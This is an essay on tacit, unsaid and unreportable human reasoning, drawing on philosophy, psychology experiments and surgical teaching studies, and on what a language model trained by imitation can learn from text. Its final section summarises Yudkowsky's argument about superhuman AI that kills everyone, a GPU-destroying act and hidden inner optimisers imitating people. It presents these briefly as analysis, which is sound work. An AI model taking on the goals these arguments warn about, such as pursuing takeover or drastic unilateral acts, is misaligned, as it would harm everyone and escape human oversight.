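# Unexpressed human reasoning and the limits of training AI to imitate visible thought

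## What unexpressed reasoning is and what a model trained by imitation is shown

Unexpressed reasoning is whatever contributes to a person's judgement but does not appear in what they say or write. Philosophers have argued about it since the 1940s, mostly under the name of tacit knowledge. It became an engineering question when developers began to build AI by training programs on human text, because such programs have no direct access to what people leave out. How much is lost depends on what people leave out and whether the program can learn it some other way.

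In Business Insider's *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides to make a move*, Carlsen, then world champion, called his choice of move partly subconscious: "suddenly I make a move and I don't know why I did it." He did say that he pictures the board and moves the pieces around on it. The interviewer had expected him to describe running a sort of film of the coming moves in his head, which he would then accept or reject. When Carlsen plays a bad move, he sees at once why it is bad and is puzzled that he could not see this a moment earlier.

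Grandmasters give reasons for their moves when asked. Mikhail Tal, world champion in 1960, used to recite many variations after each game. A chess.com post, *Carlsen, Tal, Kasparov, Kramnik, Anand, All in Unison*, repeats a joke by grandmaster Rafael Vaganian that Tal thought up all those variations after the game to support evaluations he had simply seen at the board. A third-hand joke isn't evidence about Tal. The same post also gives Garry Kasparov's more sober account, in which intuition proposes a move and calculation then checks it. On that account, a grandmaster's explanation can include the calculation but leaves out the intuition that came first.

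Suppose we train a model on thousands of such games, giving it each position with the player's move and a comment explaining the move. If the stated reason produced the move, the model may miss very little. If the player came up with the reason afterwards, the model sees a good move with a comment that doesn't describe how the player chose it, and can learn about that choice only indirectly, from the moves themselves.

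### Knowing how and being able to tell

The usual slogan for tacit knowledge, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from Michael Polanyi's 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*. Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, had already worked out most of the idea in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), an article for physicists. He wrote there that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or an entirely wrong one, and still ride.

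Polanyi's explanation distinguishes what a person attends to from what he relies on while attending to it. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts. Someone who reads the mood in a face attends to the mood and relies on features that he could list only vaguely. If he turns his attention to the features, he can no longer read the mood from them, much as a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. On this account, a better vocabulary would not enable people to state what they rely on, because a person cannot rely on a clue and inspect it at the same time.

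Polanyi uses "tacit" for a very wide range of abilities, some conscious and some unconscious. His skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not state the principle that keeps him upright. At the other extreme, Polanyi describes an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

Polanyi considers the objection that teachers do teach skills, so somebody must be able to put them into words. He answers that instruction works only so far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out, and that in this effort the pupil discovers something the teacher could not say. Words therefore leave out part of what a machine would need to learn, but the machine may still be able to learn it, since pupils regularly do so with the help of examples and practice.

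The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, used a chess example to argue against the view that intelligent action is action guided by the contemplation of truths. A strong player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he still plays badly because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

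Someone who applies maxims stupidly could be given a further maxim about how to apply them, but he might apply that one stupidly too. Ryle's general argument is that this leads to a regress. Applying a truth is itself something a person can do well or badly, and if doing it well always required considering another truth first, no intelligent act could ever begin. He borrows the form of this argument from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a new premise, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true". The pupil accepts it but still does not see that the conclusion follows. He lacks the ability to make the inference, and adding more premises does not give it to him.

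Ryle and Polanyi, who are often presented as agreeing, differ on one point that matters for training an AI. Polanyi's cyclist relies on particulars that really exist, whether or not he can name them. Ryle denies that a skilled performance needs a "shadow-act" of thinking behind it. The good player keeps to tactical principles without thinking of them. If Ryle is right, many good moves have no unspoken sentence behind them, and a player who gives one when asked has composed it for the occasion. Ryle does allow that it is always possible in principle to state why a person tends to succeed, but he denies that the person must have had that statement in mind.

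Most philosophers sided with Ryle for decades. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against him that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an article on artefacts, reproduces their definition, on which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she entertains this proposition "under a practical mode of presentation". Their case rests partly on grammar. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same grammatical structure as "Mary knows where her piano is", and knowing where the piano is requires knowing a fact that answers a question.

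The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that defenders of this view answer the regress by saying that people use knowledge without contemplating it. In Carl Ginet's example, a man leaving a room acts on his knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without saying this to himself.

The definition's weakness is its clause about a practical mode of presentation. Without the clause, a beginner would count as knowing how to swim after an instructor pointed to a swimmer and truthfully said "that is a way in which you could swim too", because the beginner would believe something true but still be unable to swim. With the clause, critics such as John Koethe suspect that "practical mode of presentation" is just another name for know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain the term by comparing it to a computer program. On her account, representing a task practically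 means breaking it down into operations that one can already carry out.

Brain damage provides some evidence but doesn't settle the dispute. After surgery for epilepsy, the patient HM could not form new memories of facts, yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Philosophers who follow Ryle infer that skill depends on a separate system. Their opponents point out that HM needed verbal instructions at the start of each trial before he could do the task. The case does seem to show that practice can improve a performance without adding to the facts a person can recall, whether or not the improvement counts as "knowledge".

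Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how consists of facts, it does not follow that patient experts could write those facts down for a machine to imitate, and defenders of the view do not claim that they could. Stanley's own example is a punch-drunk boxer who can explain himself only by re-enacting a bout and saying that this is the way he fights against a southpaw. His sentence is true, but it is useless to a machine that learns from a transcript, because "this" refers to a movement that the transcript does not record.

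So both views find the same gap in the text but describe it differently. Ryle would say the text lacks an ability that no list of sentences adds up to. For Stanley and Williamson, what's missing is a truth grasped in a particular way, which leaves slightly more room for a learner to reach the same truth by another route. The two sides may also disagree partly because they mean different things by "knowledge-that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* explains in his defence that he meant the consideration of recipes and other instructions in order to guide one's actions. This is far narrower than the sense his critics have in mind.

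The sociologist Harry Collins studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser and found that they needed contact with people who had already built one. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three classes by what keeps people from putting it into words. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone took the trouble. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is what people can have only by taking part in a society.

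*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, adds detail to the scheme. Relational knowledge stays hidden for shallow reasons, either because people keep secrets or because the expert does not realise what the novice needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational. To illustrate collective knowledge, Collins describes a martial artist who could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat. This would not be a right move, because the group decides what counts as right.

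Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit and that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". He wrote before large language models, which learn a good deal of social convention from text alone, so his claim about collective knowledge may be the most dated part of his classification. His observation that the three kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the learner still holds, and it means that one cannot tell why an explanation is missing just from its absence.

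### Unsaid, unreportable and indecomposable

Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. For training a machine, it is more useful to classify missing reasoning by what it would take to recover it, which gives different categories.

Unsaid reasoning is reasoning that a person could have put into words but did not. For example, a mathematician writes that n² is even and therefore n is even, skipping the step that the square of an odd number is odd. She would supply that step if asked. People leave things unsaid to save space, out of tact or boredom, or because they think the reader already knows them. Most of Collins's relational knowledge is unsaid in this sense.

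Unreportable reasoning is reasoning that people cannot observe in themselves and so cannot describe accurately. For example, native English speakers accept "she told me the problem" and reject "she explained me the problem", but most can only say that the second sounds wrong. A linguist may be able to give a rule, but she learned it by studying many sentences and other speakers' reactions to them, not by observing her own reasoning. The second sentence sounds wrong to her before she thinks of any rule. Her reasoning is therefore still unreportable, even if the rule describes it accurately.

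The border between what people can't report and what they merely leave unsaid can move. Polanyi cites an experiment in which people came to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but named the wrong syllables when asked. He notes that people can readily observe such clues once someone points them out. Psychologists have tested how often people can't identify the clues they rely on, and how often they give a wrong reason in good faith. Carlsen's remark sounds like a description of thinking he can't report, though surely he could report some of what he leaves out of any single answer.

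An indecomposable ability is one that a person can use only with the whole input in view, so nobody can rebuild it from the person's answers about the parts. A task can be divisible even if people can't describe how they do it. For example, nobody can say accurately how they recognise a handwritten "a", but ten thousand people could each read one letter of a ten-thousand-letter string, and a clerk could reproduce the string by writing down their answers in order.

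Polanyi reports that the British police used a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness picked the nearest match for each feature. The police treated the resulting composite as one clue among others. When the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs saw photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only from a film of him walking about. These cases suggest that a person's answers about separate features do not add up to recognising the whole face, though they do not show that no scheme could divide that recognition into parts.

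If people could fully report how they exercise an ability, somebody could presumably hand out the steps one by one. An ability that is hard to divide is therefore likely to be at least partly unreportable. But the letters show that an unreportable ability can still be divided. This bears directly on amplification, a proposal for making a stronger system by letting a human, or a model of one, split a task among many copies of a weaker model.

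### How a language model learns from the record

Call the text, actions or spoken thoughts on which developers train a model the record. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the first and longest stage of training the program works through text from the record, predicts each token from those before it, and pays a penalty according to how little probability it gave to the token that in fact followed. The average penalty is the loss:

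L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, T for the number of tokens, and xₜ for the token at position t. The loss on a token is about 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The training algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this over a very large body of text. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the people in the record continue such a text in each possible way.

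The formula's only data are the tokens, so it has no term for what an author thought. If mathematicians habitually skip a line, the model predicts best by skipping it too, and if a player made up his comment after the game, the model is trained to reproduce the made-up comment. But the formula doesn't prevent the model from developing internal steps that replace the missing thoughts, if such steps improve its predictions. People disagree about whether these steps can replace enough of what is missing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for one, has argued that words expose too little of human thought for imitation to capture it.

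After this stage, a model will continue any text in any manner. To make it answer questions, developers pay people to write good answers to a set of prompts, then train the model further on these demonstrations, usually with the same loss computed only on the answer tokens. This step, called fine-tuning, is imitation learning, which means training a model to produce what a human demonstrator would produce in the same situation. Predicting web pages is imitation in a looser sense, with the page's writer as the demonstrator. Imitation learning can also teach actions. A car can learn to steer from camera images paired with a driver's movements of the wheel, though that record also leaves out what the driver noticed.

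Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The model makes its own attempt y at a prompt x, and something scores the attempt: a test that runs the code, a checker that compares the final number, a person who gives a verdict. Training then raises the expected score, E[r(x, y)]. In the simplest method the parameters move in the direction

E[ r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ]

where ∇ log p is the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more probable. Imitation also raises log-probabilities, so the two methods are closer relatives than they look. In imitation the text comes from a person and every example counts as good. In reinforcement learning the text comes from the model, and the score decides how hard to push and in which direction.

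Current models write a chain of thought, intermediate text that precedes the final answer. If the score depends only on the answer, that text doesn't have to resemble human reasoning. The model can then learn steps that are missing from the human record, but its reasoning can also become unlike a person's. Human verdicts can include judgement that the judge cannot explain, since a rater can prefer one answer to another without saying why. Such verdicts are also used in debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge's decision determines their reward. Developers commonly use these methods one after another on the same model, so "trained by imitation" usually describes only some stages of its training.

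### What there is to imitate

When a person multiplies 17 by 24, a learner could try to imitate three things: the final answer, 408; the written reasoning, perhaps 340 + 68 = 408; or the process in the person's head. That process may differ from the written reasoning. Plenty of people would notice that 24 is one less than 25, work out 17 × 25 = 425, subtract 17, and then write the schoolbook version because a teacher wanted to see it. A record can contain only the answer and the written reasoning. A think-aloud report, in which people give a running commentary while they work, adds more reasoning to the record, but it consists of words about the process, as accurate as the speaker can make them.

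*The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) starts from a similar list, standard in the study of human culture, of three ways a practice passes between generations: a teacher explains it, a learner copies the end product, or a learner copies the actions that produce it. (The paper uses "imitation" only for copying actions, which is narrower than the usage in machine learning.) All three work poorly for tacit skills. The teacher does not know what to say. The learner cannot tell which features of the performance matter, so a novice violinist gains little by watching an orchestra. An expert's skill also includes responses to situations so rare that even a diligent observer may never see them.

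Tacit skills survive all the same, and Miton and DeDeo offer a model of how. They treat a practice as a list of two-way choices. A rider lowers her hands or raises them, relaxes her back or straightens it. Some choices go well together and some clash, and the learner can feel a clash as wasted effort. With each choice σᵢ written as +1 or −1, the probability that a learner ends up with a given pattern is proportional to

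exp( β Σ rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + τ Σ tᵢσᵢ )

The number rᵢⱼ measures how well choices i and j fit together, and β measures how sensitive the learner is to that fit. The teacher sets choice i to tᵢ, and τ measures how strictly the learner obeys. The second sum covers only the choices that the teacher fixes. In a toy case with six choices, the teacher needs to fix two, and the learner finds the other four by reducing the number of clashes. In the larger simulations, fixing about a tenth of the choices is enough. Some simulated learners then end up near-perfect, while others given the same instruction end up disastrously bad.

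These simulations use randomly drawn networks, so they show that such a route is possible but do not measure how much human teaching works this way. The route also depends on a learner who can feel that something is off. A model learning by next-token prediction gets no such feedback from horse or saddle. It has only the record and the regularities preserved in it. Reinforcement learning restores a kind of feedback, but that feedback is only as good as the score someone has defined.

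Matching the record also does not show which process a learner has acquired, because many processes give the same answers on the same cases. One person may work out 17 times 24 by multiplying 17 by 25 and subtracting 17, while another multiplies column by column. Both get 408, but they will tend to make mistakes on different problems. Similarly, a program that reproduces Carlsen's choice in every position he has played may use a very different process to pick moves, and the difference would show in positions he never reached.

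## How much of their own reasoning people can report

To check someone's explanation of a judgement, an experimenter needs to know something about what produced it. Psychologists usually learn this by changing one feature of a situation. If the change affects what people choose, and nobody mentions the feature when asked why, their explanations have left out something that influenced their choice.

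### Wrong reasons given in good faith

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reported the best-known experiments of this kind. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also showed a preference for the right-hand side. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

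In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named things, such as a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, as "ocean-moon" was for the detergent Tide. On average, such pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports were not much more accurate than guesses. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably influenced.

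People also report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an episode from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions lacked a passage about the baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect as those readers reported.

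Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their responses by applying a shared theory about what usually causes such responses, rather than by remembering their own thinking. For example, a reader who assumes that a description of a filthy crib makes a sad story sadder may report that it had that effect on them. The theory is sometimes correct, in which case the report is correct too.

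In a few places the evidence is weaker than the conclusion, as Nisbett and Wilson partly admit. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they did no better themselves at predicting what would influence people. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who says he named Tide because his mother uses it may be right about the main cause, even if the word pair helped. Critics who reanalysed one of Nisbett's related studies found signs that people had some access to what had influenced them.

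These experiments bear on reasoning that people can't report, though a tendency to pick the stockings on the right barely counts as reasoning. A model could learn this preference from people's choices, provided the record shows where each pair lay, but not from the reasons they gave. Similarly, a model could learn how someone plays chess from their moves, but not from comments they made up after the game.

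Such experiments mostly compare groups, so nobody can say which particular students named Tide because of the word pairs. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

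In 354 such trials, people noticed the swap at once only 13% of the time. Counting everything they said later in an interview raised the figure to at most 26%. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

After a swap, some explanations fit only the face the person had not chosen. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fit only the face the person had chosen, such as "because she smiled" when the face now shown was solemn, so some memory of the real choice evidently remained. Three raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional with or without one.

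Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar trick with shoppers who chose between two jams or two teas, then tasted or smelled their supposed choice again and explained it. They caught no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

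This effect, which Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness, shows that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice. It does not show that their reasons are false when nobody has swapped anything. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility because people explain swapped and unswapped choices in such similar ways, but a true account and an invented one can look alike. Like the stockings experiment, choice blindness concerns reasoning that people cannot report. The experiments with faces, jam and tea tested only quick judgements of taste that matter little to the person, but Hall, Johansson and colleagues later found the effect in moral opinions (2012) and in political attitudes and voting intentions (2013). These results still give little reason to assume that an engineer would fail to notice a swapped bridge design and defend the wrong one.

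### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that in most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed, researchers asked the wrong questions too late. On their account, people can report what they are attending to, which is whatever is in short-term memory at that moment. Someone thinking aloud only has to voice it, but to explain why he did something he has to recall, select and infer, and he may report thoughts he never had.

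In one example, a boy learned to predict correctly whether he would win at a wheel of fortune by watching patterns that signalled the result. When the experimenters asked him how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said, accurately, that he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that did not match the signals.

Ericsson and Simon make a similar point about experiments that compare groups. People in one group cannot remember why they behaved differently from people in another, because they never made that comparison. This seems right, and it applies to the stockings too. A shopper who never thought about position has no such thought to report, and she doesn't know what she would have chosen if someone had rearranged the row.

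The two sides also interpret an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier differently. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third later mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead. Nisbett and Wilson take this as evidence that even the correct reports were guesses. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. Those who didn't report it had reached the solution in a single step, so they may have had no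 intermediate thought to remember.

Reports given during a task can be very accurate. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell repeated an experiment in which people stated a rule for sorting cards and then sorted them. The original experimenters had claimed that people's sorting didn't match their stated rules. Dulany and O'Connell found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Sorting by a rule is an easy case, though, because the person already has the rule in words.

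Accurate reports can still be incomplete, and Ericsson and Simon give three reasons for this:

- The person never attended to the information. We recognise a familiar face without noticing which features we used. This is unreportable reasoning.
- The person attended to it but did not say it. People tend to fall silent when a task gets hard, which is when a listener would most like to hear them. This is unsaid reasoning.
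- The person attended to it and has since forgotten. He could have reported it at the time but no longer can, so the same thought can start as unsaid and become unreportable.

Practice also makes reasoning harder to report. Ericsson and Simon compare it to compiling a computer program, which makes the program run faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. A beginner may therefore be able to report a step that an expert cannot. Ericsson and Simon cite Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess grandmasters, who tended not to mention the information that led them directly to a move. This fits Carlsen's remark that he suddenly makes a move without knowing why.

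Writing may leave out more of a person's reasoning than speech does. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which written and spoken answers differed markedly in number and kind. The experimenter linked the difference to people judging and censoring their ideas as they wrote. That judging and censoring would be reasoning that the written answers don't show, and developers train language models mostly on writing.

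Thinking aloud would be much less useful if it changed the thinking. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did (the correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than the silent groups. All these forms of talking tended to slow people down.

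This supports Ericsson and Simon's distinction between voicing thoughts and explaining them, although Ericsson was testing his own theory. But people can get the same score with different reasoning, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that their thinking was unchanged. It also doesn't show how much of their thinking they didn't say aloud.

Most think-aloud studies have been small because transcribing and coding the recordings takes so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) automated both steps with language-processing tools. They recorded 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. The software turned each transcript into a graph of the steps the player tried, and its coding agreed moderately well with that of human coders. A sample this large lets researchers compare how different players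 search for an answer. But the game suits the method because steps such as "six times four" are easy to say aloud, and the software cannot recover what a player never said.

### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Experts try to put a procedure into words when they teach it, so what they leave out suggests what even a careful record lacks. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers, teaching junior doctors to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible.

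Afterwards one of the researchers reviewed the films and questioned the surgeons about each decision, using cognitive task analysis, a form of structured interview. The team used the interviews to make one list of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, then checked both lists against what each surgeon had said while teaching.

| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained ("how to do it") | Decisions described |
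|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan and colleagues say that the surgeons had practised the steps until they lost conscious access to them. If so, the surgeons could not have reported the missing steps, at least without help. I doubt this explains every omission. The list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, and a surgeon who doesn't mention these is probably still aware of them. Sullivan and colleagues do not say which steps each surgeon left out.

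A more basic problem is that the list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so it contains only what at least one of them could eventually put into words. Anything that none of them could say is not on the list and does not count as missing. The percentages are therefore better evidence about reasoning that people leave unsaid, or can report with help, than about reasoning that nobody can report.

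*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. This time the researchers also interviewed three surgeons who had not taught the procedure, and compiled a standard list of 46 steps. The three surgeons who taught it omitted, on average, 71% of the clinical knowledge items, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions.

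In interviews, the teachers described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with prompting. Some of the remaining third may be unreportable, and some may just reflect surgeons doing the operation differently.

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt in the femoral artery, the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it without help omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The researchers picked one surgeon at random for a structured interview, which produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate. Because they interviewed only one surgeon this way, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

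Structured interviewing is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours for one procedure. But they cite two randomised studies in which surgical trainees learned more from a course based on such interviews, so at least some of what experts leave out is worth recovering.

### When talking gets in the way

Reporting a thought can also disrupt it. In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Jonathan Schooler, Stellan Ohlsson and Kevin Brooks gave people insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly after dropping a mistaken assumption. People who thought aloud solved fewer of these problems than people who worked in silence, but thinking aloud did not have this effect on problems that people solve step by step. Schooler had earlier found that describing a face could make it harder to recognise, an effect he called verbal overshadowing.

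If thinking aloud does impair insight, a record of it contains worse thinking than people do silently, at least for some problems. But attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg (2004) found no such harm when people thought aloud about the candle problem, which asks them to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. Ericsson and Simon had already cited think-aloud studies of block puzzles in which solutions that felt sudden had developed gradually, through steps the person had voiced.

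The effect on faces has held up better, though its size depends on timing. In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated Schooler's experiment, in which people watch a film of a robbery and later try to pick the robber out of a line-up. Describing him straight after the film lowered correct identifications by about 4 percentage points, while describing him 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, lowered them by about 16 points.

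Ericsson (2002) attributes verbal overshadowing to procedures that tell people what to put into words instead of letting them say whatever comes to mind. This explanation fits the studies of faces well, because the experimenter demands a description. It fits Schooler's insight problems less well, because some people were only thinking aloud. Telling people what to say does not always hurt performance, since people who had to explain themselves did better in the 2011 meta-analysis.

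### How often people think in words

Some thoughts may be missing from the record because they were never in words. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies people's thoughts by giving them a beeper that sounds at random moments. They note what was in their mind just before each beep, and an interviewer later goes through each moment with them. In a 2008 study of 30 students by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt, students reported inner speech in about a quarter of the sampled moments, mental images in somewhat more, and a definite thought with neither words nor images in about a fifth. The students differed greatly, and some reported no inner speech.

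These figures depend on people's reports about themselves, and they describe moments of daily life, few of which involve working anything out. People can also report wordless thoughts. Hurlburt's students described theirs, and Ericsson and Simon allow that people can think in another form and translate their thoughts into words as they speak.

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They cite brain scans in which the areas that process language respond little when people do arithmetic or logic problems. They also cite people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage. Some of them can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what causes what.

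One objection is that these patients had language for decades before losing it. They may have needed it to learn to reason, even if they don't need it to keep reasoning. Gary Lupyan and colleagues found that people learned to sort unfamiliar "aliens" into two kinds faster when the kinds had names, although the names gave them no extra information. So words seem to help people form at least some categories. The aphasia cases are still good evidence that an adult can reason without using language at the time.

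If Fedorenko and colleagues are right, written reasoning is mostly a translation of thoughts that took some other form, but it can still include everything a reader needs. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 24 by picturing a 17-by-25 rectangle and trimming off a strip can write "17 × 25 − 17", which is enough for a reader to get the answer.

### Why there is no single percentage

These results can't be combined into a single figure, such as 70%, for how much of their reasoning people fail to report. Calculating one would require a complete list of what contributed to a judgement, and nobody has one. The surgeons' percentages are shares of a checklist, and a longer checklist, or one that split each step in two, would give different percentages for the same lesson. The 13% from the face experiment is the share of card tricks that people noticed, so it does not mean that they were unaware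 of 87% of their reasons.

The figures also depend on which tasks the experimenters picked and how they asked. Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would miss, whereas the card-sorting experiments used rules that people could easily state. Asking the cricothyrotomy teachers more questions was enough to raise the share of the list they reported from 44% to 66%.

The figures measure how complete or accurate one kind of report is, for one task and one way of asking. That is still useful to someone choosing what to train a model on. A recording of a person sorting cards by a stated rule may contain nearly everything a model needs to predict where the next card goes. A surgeon's lesson may leave out more than half of how the operation is done, and it would be worth asking the surgeon more questions before concluding that the rest can't be put into words.

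## The argument that imitating words cannot capture human thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that the gap between what people think and what they say limits any AI that learns by imitation. His argument is item 32 of *AGI Ruin*, a list he published in 2022 of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. The item is a single paragraph without examples. In the revised version that MIRI published in 2025, its steps are roughly these:

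1. People's words expose only part of their thinking. They "only trace our real thoughts".
2. The part they don't expose does essential work, so words alone give an "impoverished" version of thought.
3. Nobody can put the hidden part into a dataset, so no model can learn it by direct imitation.
4. It is therefore "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely on imitating words, or anything else that people can read.
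5. The exception is a system powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". But such a system no longer really works by imitating human thought.

By "powerful," Yudkowsky means much more than passing exams. Elsewhere in the list, he asks for an AI that could carry out one task large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual stand-in, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI.

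Item 32 could be a prediction that imitation will only get so far, or an objection to a safety plan in which developers hope that a system trained on human words will think in a human way and so be easier to trust. Its place in the list suggests the second reading, since the items around it are about whether people can understand what goes on inside an AI. Yudkowsky made a similar objection in an online discussion in 2022. He agreed that developers can train powerful systems to imitate human thoughts, but expected that in the limit this would produce a powerful optimiser that works out how to imitate people. An optimiser here is a process inside the model that searches for ways to reach a goal.

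### Whether the hidden part is essential, and whether it is lost

The experiments on self-report support the claim that words expose only part of thought. The claim that the hidden part is essential is harder to assess, because Yudkowsky gives no argument for it in item 32. Ryle's chess player, who can recite every maxim and still plays badly, supports it. But some of what people leave out is not useful. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right never mentioned position, and a model that learned only from their stated reasons would lose nothing by missing it. Relatedly, Yudkowsky warns in item 20 that people who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors, and that a model that learns faithfully from their ratings will learn the errors too.

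A machine may also be able to do the same work without imitating people. The first item in the MIRI version describes AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. It used no human games, so it had no access to human players' thoughts, spoken or unspoken. AlphaZero shows that a machine can become very strong without recovering what experts leave out, at least in tasks where performance can be scored. It isn't a counterexample to a claim about imitation, because it learned from winning and losing.

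The claim that nobody can put hidden thoughts into a dataset is true of the thoughts themselves, but a dataset can contain their effects. Suppose a chess player has decided to attack the enemy king and tells no one. Her next ten moves all depend on that decision, so a model will predict them better if it can infer the plan from the first two or three. If z stands for a thought she might be having, the rules of probability give

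p(next move | moves so far) = Σ_z p(z | moves so far) · p(next move | z, moves so far)

The training loss depends only on the left-hand side. But one way to get that side right is to work out what she is probably thinking and then what she would do if she were thinking it, as the right-hand side describes.

Yudkowsky himself made a stronger version of this point in a 2023 essay, which argued that GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, are predictors and not imitators. Much of the text on the internet took people hours or days to produce, but a model has to predict each token in a fixed and fairly small number of steps. A person can make up the nonsense word "mongo" without effort, but predicting it would require knowing a great deal about how that person's mind works. Similarly, scientists who write up an experiment only have to report what happened, while the model has to predict it. Predicting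 text perfectly would therefore take more intelligence than writing it did, and the training task does not limit a model to the human level.

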